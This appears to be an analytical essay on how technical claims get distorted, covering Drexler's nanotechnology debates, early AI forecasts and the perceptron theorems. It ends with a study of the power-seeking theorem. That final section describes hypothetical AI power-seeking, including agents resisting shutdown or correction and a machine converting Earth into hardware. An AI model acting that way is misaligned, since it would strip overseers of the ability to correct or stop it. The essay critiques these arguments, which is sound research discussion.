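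Drexler supplied the image of the robot arm and the phrase "atom by atom", while the fingers seem to have come from critics. He also kept using the arm. In his essay, he cites his 2001 *Scientific American* article, *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*, as evidence that he corrected the cartoon at the time. According to that article's subtitle, "the tiniest robots" would transform society. A reader pointed out on a forum that Drexler also asks people in the article to picture a robotic arm taking tools from a conveyor belt and applying them to a workpiece. That arm holds a tool rather than a bare atom, so the picture is consistent with *Nanosystems*, but few people without a background in chemistry would notice the difference.

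In his essay, Drexler also complains of "a mythos of swarming nanobots", without mentioning *Engines of Creation*. In that book he imagined a replicator that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours allows 36 doublings, which would produce about 68 billion replicators, the number he gave. In less than a day, he wrote, the copies would weigh a ton. He acknowledged that a replicator needs materials, energy and instructions, and that this one floats in a bottle of chemicals that would run out long before the copies weighed that much. But he also warned in the book that replicating assemblers threatened life on Earth, so readers who remembered runaway robots were remembering something he had written. He later changed the emphasis, and in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued for desktop factories instead of microscopic self-replicating machines.

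### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes (hollow cages of carbon atoms), published *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in Scientific American in September 2001. He asked how soon we would see Drexler's robots and replied, "The simple answer is never." Finney (2001) posted long extracts to a mailing list and remarked that the article had little new for anyone who knew Smalley's criticisms.

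Smalley began with the fact that each chemical bond depends on the positions of all the atoms nearby. A robot adding one atom would therefore have to control the surrounding atoms too, and he supposed that it would need a separate arm for each. The arms wouldn't all fit, because they are made of atoms themselves and the region where the reaction happens is only about a nanometre across. This is the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom would bond to the hand holding it, so the robot often couldn't release it in the right place.

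The "fat fingers" problem is a good objection to a robot that grips every atom separately. The machine in *Nanosystems* holds a whole molecule by a handle, and most of the molecule's atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to each other. The "sticky fingers" problem partly applies to Drexler's design too. A tool has to hold its load firmly while moving it and then release it, so the load must bind more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool. In the diamond example above, the designers chose a reaction that they expected to meet this condition, but they would have to find a suitable reaction for every other step as well.

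### The exchange of 2003

In 2003 Drexler wrote Smalley an open letter accusing him of misrepresentation. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the letter and three others in Chemical & Engineering News. Drexler wrote that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, "neither have nor need these 'Smalley fingers'". He said he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, not manipulating individual atoms. That is true of his technical work but hard to reconcile with *Engines of Creation*.

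Smalley apologised for any offence and asked what the assembler would use in place of fingers. He argued that if it used enzymes, it would need water, and so couldn't make steel, silicon or anything else that living things can't make. If it worked without water, he said, Drexler would have to explain a chemistry "that has eluded us for centuries".

Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes and no roaming robots. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without water, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could do the work of a solvent. If one set of conditions gave the wrong product, engineers would choose different conditions or make something else.

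In the last letter, Smalley finally made an objection that applies to the design in *Nanosystems*. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but most of the time it will be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

This objection doesn't depend on fingers, and only testing the reactions could settle it. Drexler said that his analysis had withstood ten years of scrutiny, but that doesn't show that the reactions would work in a laboratory. Smalley gave no list of reactions that had failed. He took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler privately agreed with him, which doesn't follow. He ended by accusing Drexler of scaring children, after reading school essays in which nearly half the pupils assumed that self-replicating robots were possible.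 According to Baum, Smalley also believed that talk of such dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology, which he had spent a decade promoting.

### Objections to the design itself

Jones also criticised the cartoon, calling a typical picture of a nanorobot highly implausible to a physicist in his Physics World article *The future of nanotechnology*. But he went through the design as well. Jones (2005), in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, says that many opponents thought the proposals too obviously flawed to deserve serious arguments, which supports Drexler's complaint about the reception of his work. Jones also criticised supporters for tending to answer every objection by saying that *Nanosystems* had worked it all out and that nobody had found an error in it.

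He first worried that the parts might not keep their shape. Designers had drawn tiny gears and bearings with modelling software that treats a structure as stable if its atoms have the right number of bonds and the bonds aren't too distorted. But the atoms on real surfaces often rearrange, and some small diamond clusters end up with a graphite-like coating. A gear whose surface changed like this might not fit the next one.

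Jones accepted that *Nanosystems* used the right method to calculate heat motion and showed that an arm's tip could stay within an atom's width of its target. But he doubted that this was enough for a complex machine. The simulations he had seen held some points of the structure still, whereas real mountings would wobble too.

He criticized the book's friction estimates more directly, calling them "much too low" where he could compare them with detailed simulations of sliding diamond surfaces. The machines would have enormous internal surfaces and run at high power, so even modest friction could overheat them and make their parts less stable. He also pointed out that the book gave only an outline of the electric motor that was supposed to drive everything.

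The factory also has to take in a steady supply of raw materials while keeping water and oxygen out. Drexler had sketched a sorting device for this, and supporters pointed to the pumps in cell membranes. Jones replied that those pumps work because they are flexible, and that they can occasionally let the wrong molecule through without harm, which Drexler's device could not.

Jones's last challenge was to explain how anyone would develop the proposed machines. Robert Freitas, a supporter of the proposal, wanted to start with scanning probe microscopes, which can push single atoms around with a sharp tip. Jones referred readers to the physicist Philip Moriarty's critique of one of Freitas's proposals for an idea of the "formidable difficulties" involved. Drexler preferred to begin with soft, protein-like machines in water and use them to build harder ones. Jones could not see how the soft machines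 would lead to the hard ones, since the two kinds need incompatible surroundings and designs.

None of this proves that the design would fail, and Jones did not claim that it did. He set out the research that would answer each question. In the comments under his post, he said that as a referee he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop the technology, but would suggest $2 million for these preliminary studies. *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* records him telling the charity evaluator GiveWell that the step from soft to hard machines was completely unclear, but that nobody could rule it out on specific technical grounds.

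### What the 2006 review said

The US Congress asked the National Research Council, part of the national academies of science, whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as they do in a growing crystal. The council's committee also chose to examine Drexler's kind of manufacturing, and the council published the committee's conclusions in *A Matter of Size* (2006).

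According to Drexler's essay, the committee found that his technical arguments rely on accepted science and amount to a "theoretical analysis demonstrating the possibility" of devices that nobody can build yet. He quotes the committee's words accurately. However, the review joins the two statements with "but", not "and", and its endnote shows that the second statement is quoted from *Nanosystems*. The committee didn't dispute Drexler's description of his own work, but repeating it is not the same as finding that he had demonstrated anything.

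He also leaves out the main conclusion. The committee found the ideas difficult to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key concepts in an experiment. It said four things could not "be reliably predicted at this time": the range of chemical reactions such systems could eventually carry out, their error rates, their speed and their energy efficiency. *Nanosystems* calculates all four. The committee accepted that such calculations were possible, but not that they could reliably predict what engineers would eventually achieve. It also could not say which line of research would lead there. In its summary, the committee added that it "did not learn of verifiable results of experimentation" that would support a reliable prediction of feasibility.

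Drexler mentions that the committee compared his work to early studies of rockets. The committee cited Konstantin Tsiolkovski's 1903 paper, but in the same sentence it also compared Drexler's work to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

Drexler's claim in a footnote that his account simplifies a complex story "without rounding false" is wrong for his summary of the review. A funder who relied on that summary could think that an official committee had confirmed the physics and that only the engineering remained. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the models. Citing the review as a rejection would be just as misleading, because the committee never said that the machines were impossible. It reported that most scientists and engineers in the field thought it too early to predict what such systems could ultimately do.

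### What has been built

Researchers could already place single atoms before the review. Scientists at IBM had spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface cooled to four degrees above absolute zero. This is fairly close to the cartoon, and it worked because xenon atoms bond so weakly. Strong bonds are harder to work with, but the National Research Council describes one group that used a microscope tip to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction, and another that placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal in 2004. The committee called these experiments slow and very difficult, and saw "a vast gulf" between them and industrial production.

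Chemists have since made more capable molecular machines, mostly by ordinary synthesis. *Photochemical Energy Conversion with Artificial Molecular Machines* notes that Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing and making molecular machines. *Site-to-site peptide transport on a molecular platform using a small-molecule robotic arm* (2020) describes a molecule that moves a short chain of amino acids from one place to another. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (2020) uses the term Drexler made famous, but its device makes polymer chains, not objects of any chosen design.

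The experiments in *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* (2021) come closer to mechanosynthesis. The researchers used a microscope tip to join molecules with strong bonds on a flat surface. They present this as a partial answer to the fat-fingers objection, since the surface lines up the molecules without the need for fingers. The method depends on that surface, so it doesn't show how to build a three-dimensional object.

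Nobody has built a nanofactory or the stiff diamond machinery that would go into one. According to the Foresight Institute, when an interviewer asked Jones about his six challenges, he said there had been some progress on the first three with simulation software, but that this progress seemed to stop around 2008. He knew of none on the motor or on keeping the interior clean. In a talk at the US Department of Energy, Drexler (2015) proposed a more modest first stage, in which machines position catalytic tools while a liquid carries in the building blocks. This is close to the enzyme-like tool in a liquid that Smalley had said was necessary, although Smalley thought such a tool could make little beyond the materials of living things.

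It is unclear whether the cartoon held the field back. In 2003 Drexler blamed slow American progress on "the dangerous illusion that it is infeasible". Jones told GiveWell that the main reason was that the science is hard, though he suspected that the competitiveness and specialisation of American science did discourage grand visions. He estimated that investors and governments had put about £1 billion into scanning tunnelling microscopy, a tool that Freitas's route depends on. In the comments on his 2005 post, he had said that few scientists applied for grants because few thought the idea had "the remotest chance of working". Some of them may have had the fingers objection in mind, and others friction and unstable surfaces, but nobody seems to have asked them.

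## Did early AI researchers say what they are remembered as saying?

Nobody has built Drexler's machines, so the argument over his design is unresolved. Early claims about artificial intelligence are easier to judge, because their deadlines passed long ago and most of the original texts survive. According to popular histories, the field's founders expected to solve the problem in a single summer, then promised a thinking machine within ten years, and two leading researchers later proved that neural networks can't compute even a simple logical function. Some of these stories are much more accurate than others.

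### Rosenblatt's perceptron and the newspapers

In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. It learns from examples how to sort patterns, so nobody has to write rules for it. In July 1958 the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, which funded the project, presented it to the press in Washington. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine one day to walk, talk, see, write, "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes another Times headline from that month, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

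The demonstration was much more modest. Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron on an IBM computer and gave it pictures of a square on the left or right of a field. After 30 to 40 examples it had learned the difference, and it got 97 of 100 test pictures right. But it classified pictures by how much they overlapped. If triangles and squares of similar size had appeared on both sides at random, it could not have told the triangles from the squares.

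Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, complained that the newspapers had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster, and insisted that a perceptron was a model of the brain rather than an invention for recognising patterns. But some of the claims came from Rosenblatt himself. Rosenblatt (1958) had announced in his laboratory's magazine that a machine able to identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" would soon exist. The Times also attributed to him the forecast that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names.

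Rosenblatt's 1962 book was far more careful than his public claims. In it, he listed fifteen unsolved problems and acknowledged that the simplest perceptrons could not recognise a square in one place after learning it in another. Like Drexler, he made bolder claims in public than in his technical work, so critics of those claims were attacking something he had said.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

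The best-known criticism came from two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, analysed a machine that works in two stages. Its input is a picture made of black and white squares. In the first stage, a set of features each respond to part of the picture with a 1 or a 0. One feature might give a 1 whenever two particular squares are both black. In the second stage, an output unit multiplies each feature's answer by a weight and adds up the results. It fires, meaning that it answers yes, if the total is above a threshold θ:

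w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₘfₘ > θ.

Training changes the weights and the threshold but not the features. Rosenblatt had proved that if some choice of weights gives the right answer for every picture, a simple training rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. For some tasks no such choice exists, and Minsky and Papert wanted to know which ones.

Without limits on the features, the question is trivial, because one feature could compute the whole answer and the output unit could pass it on. So they studied perceptrons whose features each depend on only a few squares, or on squares within a small area. They defined a perceptron's order as the largest number of squares that any one of its features depends on.

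One of their main examples was parity, the question of whether the number of black squares is odd. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one feature depends on every square in the picture. Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, gives the proof in modern terms:

1. Rewrite each feature as a combination of simpler ones, each of which checks whether all the squares in some set are black. This never raises the order.
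2. Parity does not depend on where the black squares are. We can therefore average the weights over every rearrangement of the squares, after which all features that check the same number of squares have the same weight.
3. The weighted total now depends only on t, the number of black squares. It is a polynomial in t, and its degree is no higher than the order.
4. To compute parity for n squares, the total must be below the threshold when t is 0, above it when t is 1, below it when t is 2, and so on up to n. It crosses the threshold n times, which takes a polynomial of degree n or more. The order must therefore be n.

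Their other main example was connectedness, the question of whether the black squares form a single piece. Suppose each feature covers only a small area. Minsky and Papert drew a long figure in separate pieces that becomes connected if we redraw either end in a certain way, but not if we redraw both. No feature covers both ends, so if redrawing the left end adds L to the total and redrawing the right end adds R, redrawing both adds L + R. Either change alone has to lift the total above the threshold, so L and R are both positive, and the two changes together lift it higher still. The perceptron therefore wrongly classifies the last figure as connected.

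A similar limit applies if we restrict the number of squares each feature can depend on instead of the area. According to Liu, the number needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of squares in the picture. Minsky and Papert report that for a grid of 100 by 100 squares whose opposite edges join up, some features must depend on many hundreds of squares each. An ordinary program that works one step at a time can solve the same problem while storing only two positions on the grid.

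These theorems are correct, but people disagreed about how much they mattered. H. D. Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people also can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but not as a practical tool for recognising patterns.

### Why exclusive-or is easy

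Exclusive-or (XOR), the two-input case of parity, is a logical function that is true when exactly one input is 1. A single unit connected directly to the inputs x and y can't compute it. Suppose the unit fires when ax + by > θ. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ can't be negative. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so a and b must each be greater than θ. But then a + b is also greater than θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1.

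Adding a hidden layer, a row of units between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. Let h₁ fire if x + y is above 0.5, let h₂ fire if x + y is above 1.5, and let the output fire if h₁ − h₂ is above 0.5.

| x | y | x + y | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

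This doesn't contradict the parity theorem, because both hidden units depend on both inputs, as the theorem requires. The perceptron in Minsky and Papert's book can also compute XOR if one of its features fires when x and y are both 1. The total x + y − 2xy is then 1 exactly when x and y differ. Their introduction includes a class of perceptrons whose features are themselves threshold units that may depend on the whole picture. Today we would call that a network with one hidden layer.

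The same method works for parity with 100 inputs, using 100 hidden units. The first fires if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit gives them alternating weights of 1 and −1. A network of this kind can therefore compute parity, but every hidden unit must connect to every input, which takes 10,000 connections between the two layers.

XOR was not much of a problem for Rosenblatt's hardware either. His Mark I had 400 light sensors and 512 features, each connected to at most 40 sensors. If every feature had used all 40 connections and the wiring was random, about five features on average would have covered both sensors in any given pair. The theorem does rule out parity over all 400 sensors, since no feature covered more than 40.

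Specialists knew about hidden layers well before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limits of a single layer and noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function. But nobody had a dependable way to train the extra layers.

### The guess about more layers

Minsky and Papert discussed multilayer networks only briefly, near the end of *Perceptrons*, in a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces. They saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, would carry over to machines with many layers. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and acknowledged that someone might still find a powerful learning theorem.

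They gave some grounds for this, writing that a network with no loops, in which every layer has a limited order, can compute only functions of limited order. That is right for a fixed number of layers, but a designer can add layers as the picture grows. For example, a network can find the parity of 128 inputs in seven rounds by taking the XOR of each pair, then the XOR of each pair of results, and so on, with only a few connections per unit.

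The guess was wrong. In the 1980s researchers showed that they could train hidden layers with back-propagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how to change each weight. Rosenblatt's 1962 book already had a section on "back-propagating" corrections, but he had not found a version that worked reliably. The modern method lacks the guarantee that Minsky and Papert had hoped for, since training can settle on a poor solution, but it usually works well enough in practice. Today's language models are all networks with many layers.

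The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2026, *Quote Origin*) calls the 1969 judgement "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology". This is harsh on two people who said they were guessing and invited others to disprove their guess. But they put it in a book of theorems, where readers could easily give it more weight than it deserved.

The claim that neural networks cannot compute XOR combines Minsky and Papert's theorem with their guess. They proved the theorem only for networks with restricted features, and their guess about networks with many layers was unproven. Somebody who remembers the two as a single result will think they proved it for all neural networks. Lehigh University's *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, a page from a library exhibition, makes part of this mistake. It lists XOR as one of the main problems that Minsky and Papert found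 in Rosenblatt's design, but leaves out the restriction on features.

### Whether the book ended the research

Another part of the legend is that the book destroyed the field. *Chapter 9*, a current university course text, gives a careful version of this claim. It accepts the theorems but blames AI researchers' interpretation of them for a near-complete abandonment of neural networks that lasted over a decade.

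The dates don't fit that explanation very well. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved from neural networks to antennas and telephone equipment by about 1966. At about the same time, a group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up its neural network machine and began work on a robot called Shakey. The researchers Olazaran interviewed for *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) mostly said instead that they left because they could not train more than one layer. Widrow said his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". He also thought Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron so narrowly that they could prove it couldn't do anything.

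These are memories from decades later, and scientists may prefer to say they left because of a technical problem than because a rival beat them. Minsky and Papert could also have driven researchers away before their book was published, because their arguments circulated long before then. Minsky published criticisms of perceptrons in 1961 and argued with Rosenblatt at conferences. Charles Rosen, who led the Stanford Research Institute group, recalled that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Papert wrote in 1988 that he and Minsky had acted partly because they thought misleading work on neural networks was wasting money and effort.

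Money probably mattered at least as much as the arguments. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency supplied about three-quarters of American AI funding in the decade from 1964. Most of the agency's money went to a few centres for symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols and rules. KubeDojo's *Chapter 17* cites a Navy official's remarks on how much more this was than the Navy gave Rosenblatt. Rosen's group eventually got agency funding for Shakey, but he said it took up to two years, partly because some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons.

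Olazaran concludes that the rise of symbolic AI led most people to read the book as showing that neural networks had no future. He writes of "interpretative flexibility", meaning that researchers could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. This is persuasive about what the theorems implied for larger networks, though the theorems themselves were not open to interpretation. The book seems to have ended a line of research that was already in trouble, and then become a simple explanation for its decline.

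Papert also disliked the simple explanation. In an essay that Daily Papert republished as *One AI or Many?*, he retold it as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, including the part he plays in the standard history.

### A summer at Dartmouth

The idea that the founders of the field expected to solve AI in one summer comes from a 1955 funding proposal. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wanted ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College in 1956. They based the project on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The problems they listed included getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

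"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) forecast that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" over the summer, so progress on a single problem would have been enough. The proposal also made a far more ambitious conjecture, that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, but it gave no date for achieving this. The popular version applies the summer deadline to the conjecture.

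The real proposal was still optimistic, as funding proposals often are. But the four men didn't forecast human-level AI, so it would be unfair to count the proposal as a failed forecast of it.

### Simon's deadlines

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell did set deadlines. In a 1957 talk, published the next year, Simon made four predictions for the following ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the wording. A computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", one would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The fourth prediction, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote in a chapter on Simon, was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements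 about their characteristics.

The chess prediction is the easiest to grade, and it failed. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997, forty years after the prediction instead of ten. The condition about the rules doesn't change this, since no program in 1968 was anywhere near good enough for the rules to matter. The psychology prediction is much harder to grade, because a generous judge could count almost any theory that compares thinking to information processing toward it.

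When a philosopher asked Simon for the source of the chess prediction, he gave the reference and recommended reading the whole article. He did not claim that anyone had misquoted him. In the same exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. It is hard to agree that they were successful, since the deadline was part of the prediction.

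Others have changed the chess prediction in both directions. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopedia entry, says Simon predicted victory over a grandmaster, a much lower bar than the world championship. It then says he was off by a factor of four. That is right for the championship but not for a grandmaster, because the computer Deep Thought had already beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988.

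The website AGIRecord collects failed predictions of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It includes the chess prediction and lists 1968 as the predicted arrival date. But a chess program can become champion without being able to do anything else, as Deep Blue showed.

The talk also contained a much broader claim. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* quotes Simon and Newell as saying that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use such words about machines without carefully defining them. Only the four narrower predictions had a ten-year deadline, but, as with Dartmouth, it is easy to attach the narrow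 claim's date to the broad one.

In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. People usually quote this forecast fairly, though Swarthmore College dates it to the late 1960s while giving the right deadline of 1985. The forecast was wrong, since no machine came close in 1985. It doesn't matter whether employers would have chosen to use such machines, because the forecast was about what machines would be able to do.

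### Minsky in *Life*

The most extreme forecast is also the one least certain to have been made. In November 1970, Life magazine published Brad Darrach's article about Shakey, "Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person". Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. Minsky reportedly added that it would reach the level of a genius a few months later, and that its powers would be incalculable soon after that.

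Minsky denied saying this, as Pamela McCorduck recorded in her 1979 history of AI. He had reason to, since it made him look foolish. But there are also reasons to doubt Darrach. Shakey could find its way around a room of large blocks and push one into another room, whereas the contents page advertised "a machine with a mind of its own". Researchers who had worked on the robot criticised the article heavily. Rosen said Darrach had described the robot fairly well but had also written "much rubbish", though he admitted the publicity was useful.

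Without a recording or notes from the interview, we can't tell who was right. A writer can still use the quotation, but should say that it comes from Darrach and that Minsky disputed it. The quotation shouldn't count as a confirmed failed prediction.

The promise to solve AI in a summer and the proof that neural networks can't compute XOR are inventions of later retellings. Without these, the early researchers' record looks only slightly better. Simon's predictions about chess and general work did not come true by the dates he set, and in 1958 Rosenblatt announced a machine that he could not build. Minsky and Papert were too pessimistic when they guessed that networks with more layers would lead nowhere.

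## What does the power-seeking theorem prove, and how is it retold?

Marvin Minsky also thought up an example that researchers still cite to explain why advanced AI might be dangerous. He imagined a machine whose task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and which turns the whole planet, people included, into computing hardware. It does this because more hardware would help with the proof, as it would with almost any hard task, and not out of hostility to people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general idea its standard statement in 2012, under the name instrumental convergence. He expected many intelligent agents to pursue things such as survival and resources, because these help with a wide range of goals.

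*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem about when this happens. People have drawn much broader conclusions from it than the mathematics supports, as they did with Minsky and Papert's theorems.

### Candy now, or a choice later

The theorem is about an agent in a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent takes an action, which leads to another state. A policy specifies an action for every state. A reward function gives every state a number and represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy collects the most reward possible.

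Alexander Turner's explainer, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, uses a very small world of this kind. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the technical name for such a world.) The agent can eat candy now, or wait and then choose between eating chocolate and hugging a friend. It stays forever in whichever of these three states it reaches. Suppose it values future rewards nearly as much as immediate ones, so that almost all that matters is where it ends up. We can assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the final states in six ways.

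| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Eat candy |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Eat candy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Wait |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Wait |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Wait |

Waiting is best in four of the six. The agent gets no reward for keeping its options open, but if it waits, it can still reach two of the three final states, usually including the best one. If the agent looked only one step ahead, waiting would lose this advantage, because the waiting state's own reward is equally likely to be higher or lower than the candy's.

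Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many different reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of n final states is worth n/(n + 1) on average. An agent that has eaten the candy can reach only one final state, worth 1/2, while an agent that has waited can still reach two, the better of which is worth 2/3. Waiting is therefore more power-seeking than eating the candy, in the paper's sense.

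As with the candy, if being switched off is one of a thousand final states, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward, then shutdown is the best outcome for only one reward function in a thousand. The researchers apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. Touching a ghost leads to a "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach, so avoiding the ghosts is optimal for most reward functions.

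### The conditions

The general proof works by swapping rewards. In any row of the table where candy is best, exchanging the rewards for candy and chocolate produces a row where waiting is best. Each row that favours candy is therefore paired with one that favours waiting, and the two rows where the hug is best are left over. In larger worlds, the theorem applies if the futures available after one action contain a copy of those available after the other. "Most" then means that at least as many rearrangements of a reward function favour the action with more options as favour the alternative.

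The theorem requires certain symmetries in the world, which are not always present. Driving to the nearest airport is a good start for a journey to almost any random point on Earth, as Turner notes in his explainer, but not for somebody with a private jet that can take off from anywhere. The result also depends on which outcomes we count as separate states. If the candy came in three flavours and the agent could choose among them, "eat candy" would lead to three of the five final states, and would be the best choice under most reward functions. It is not obvious that a model of the real world should treat shutdown as a single state.

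An action that leads to more power isn't always the better choice. Turner and colleagues describe a small world in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second move is optimal twice as often, because for most goals going through the more powerful state is a detour.

The count also weights every rearrangement equally, whereas developers choose reward functions for a purpose. If a developer gives candy the highest reward, an optimal agent eats the candy, and the other rows of the table are irrelevant. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others, but they suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

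Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally and can observe its world completely. The researchers point out that real tasks are rarely fully observable and trained systems are rarely optimal. They write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power. But a page earlier they make a more memorable claim, that agents maximizing average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

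### How it became "AI will seek power"

Some of the overstatement came from Turner himself. His explainer once had "Provably" in its title where it now has "Often", and a later post under his username, TurnTrout, still uses the old title. After the researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy found a problem with his interpretation, he wrote in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* that his results did not quite show that agents seek states with more control over the future, and that he would soften his language. Yet in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) wrote that since most goals conflict with ours, his theorems suggest "the agent would very probably resist correction". This treats a count of possible reward functions as a probability about what an actual agent would do, but an agent's behavior also depends on its training.

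Other retellings leave out more of the theorem's conditions. The description of an interview with Turner, TDS podcast's *Will powerful AIs tend to seek power?*, says to expect power-seeking from highly capable AI systems "by default", without mentioning optimal policies or reward functions. An online summary, EA Crux Project's *Instrumental Convergence*, says the paper proves that optimal policies seek power "in most MDPs". This applies "most" to worlds instead of reward functions, and nobody has counted how many worlds the result covers.

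Critics of this research have also broadened the claim. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of studies of scheming AI, Summerfield and colleagues describe instrumental convergence as the idea that "whatever objective a model is given", gathering power is the best way to achieve it. They base this on the theorem, saying that power maximizes the reward averaged over all possible reward functions. But Turner and colleagues define power as that average. An agent with one particular goal gains nothing from being able to achieve the others, and for two of the six goals in the table it should eat the candy.

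The differences between the theorem and its retellings affect what people do. Someone who thinks mathematicians have proved that AI will seek power has little reason to test whether a training method prevents it.

### How it became "they think AI will be evil"

Some sceptics treat the argument as a claim about the machine's character. "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 article by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, is cited by Turner and colleagues as an example of the view that people worry because they imagine AI systems as human. A HumanProgress article about why real AIs, unlike the fictional HAL 9000, are not afraid to die names instrumental convergence correctly, but describes it as the accidental creation of "power-hungry AI systems". That wording makes it easy to misread the argument as a prediction that AI will be evil, and then to dismiss it because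 computers have not been given cravings.

The agent in the candy example has no such appetite. Joe Carlsmith made the same point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a long report setting out the case for concern. He wrote that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so AI systems with problematic objectives will have an incentive to seek it. He distinguished this from the argument that "humans seek power, therefore AIs will too". Replying that machines lack our evolutionary history therefore doesn't address his argument.

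Carlsmith raises a better objection. Developers can try to build systems that don't seek power, whereas evolution was not directed at that goal, and succeeding may not be very hard. The HumanProgress article similarly compares AI development to domesticating animals, with designers selecting for friendliness and obedience. This objection is compatible with the theorem because it is about which reward functions and systems people will actually produce.

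### Turner's second thoughts

In May 2023 Turner added a note to his explainer, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". In a memo published in March 2024, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems. He is criticizing the theorem's relevance more than how other people quote it.

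His reason is that in the theorem, the reward function is a goal that the agent pursues perfectly, while in practice reward is a tool for training. It controls how strongly each attempt changes the network, and the finished network need not be trying to get reward at all.

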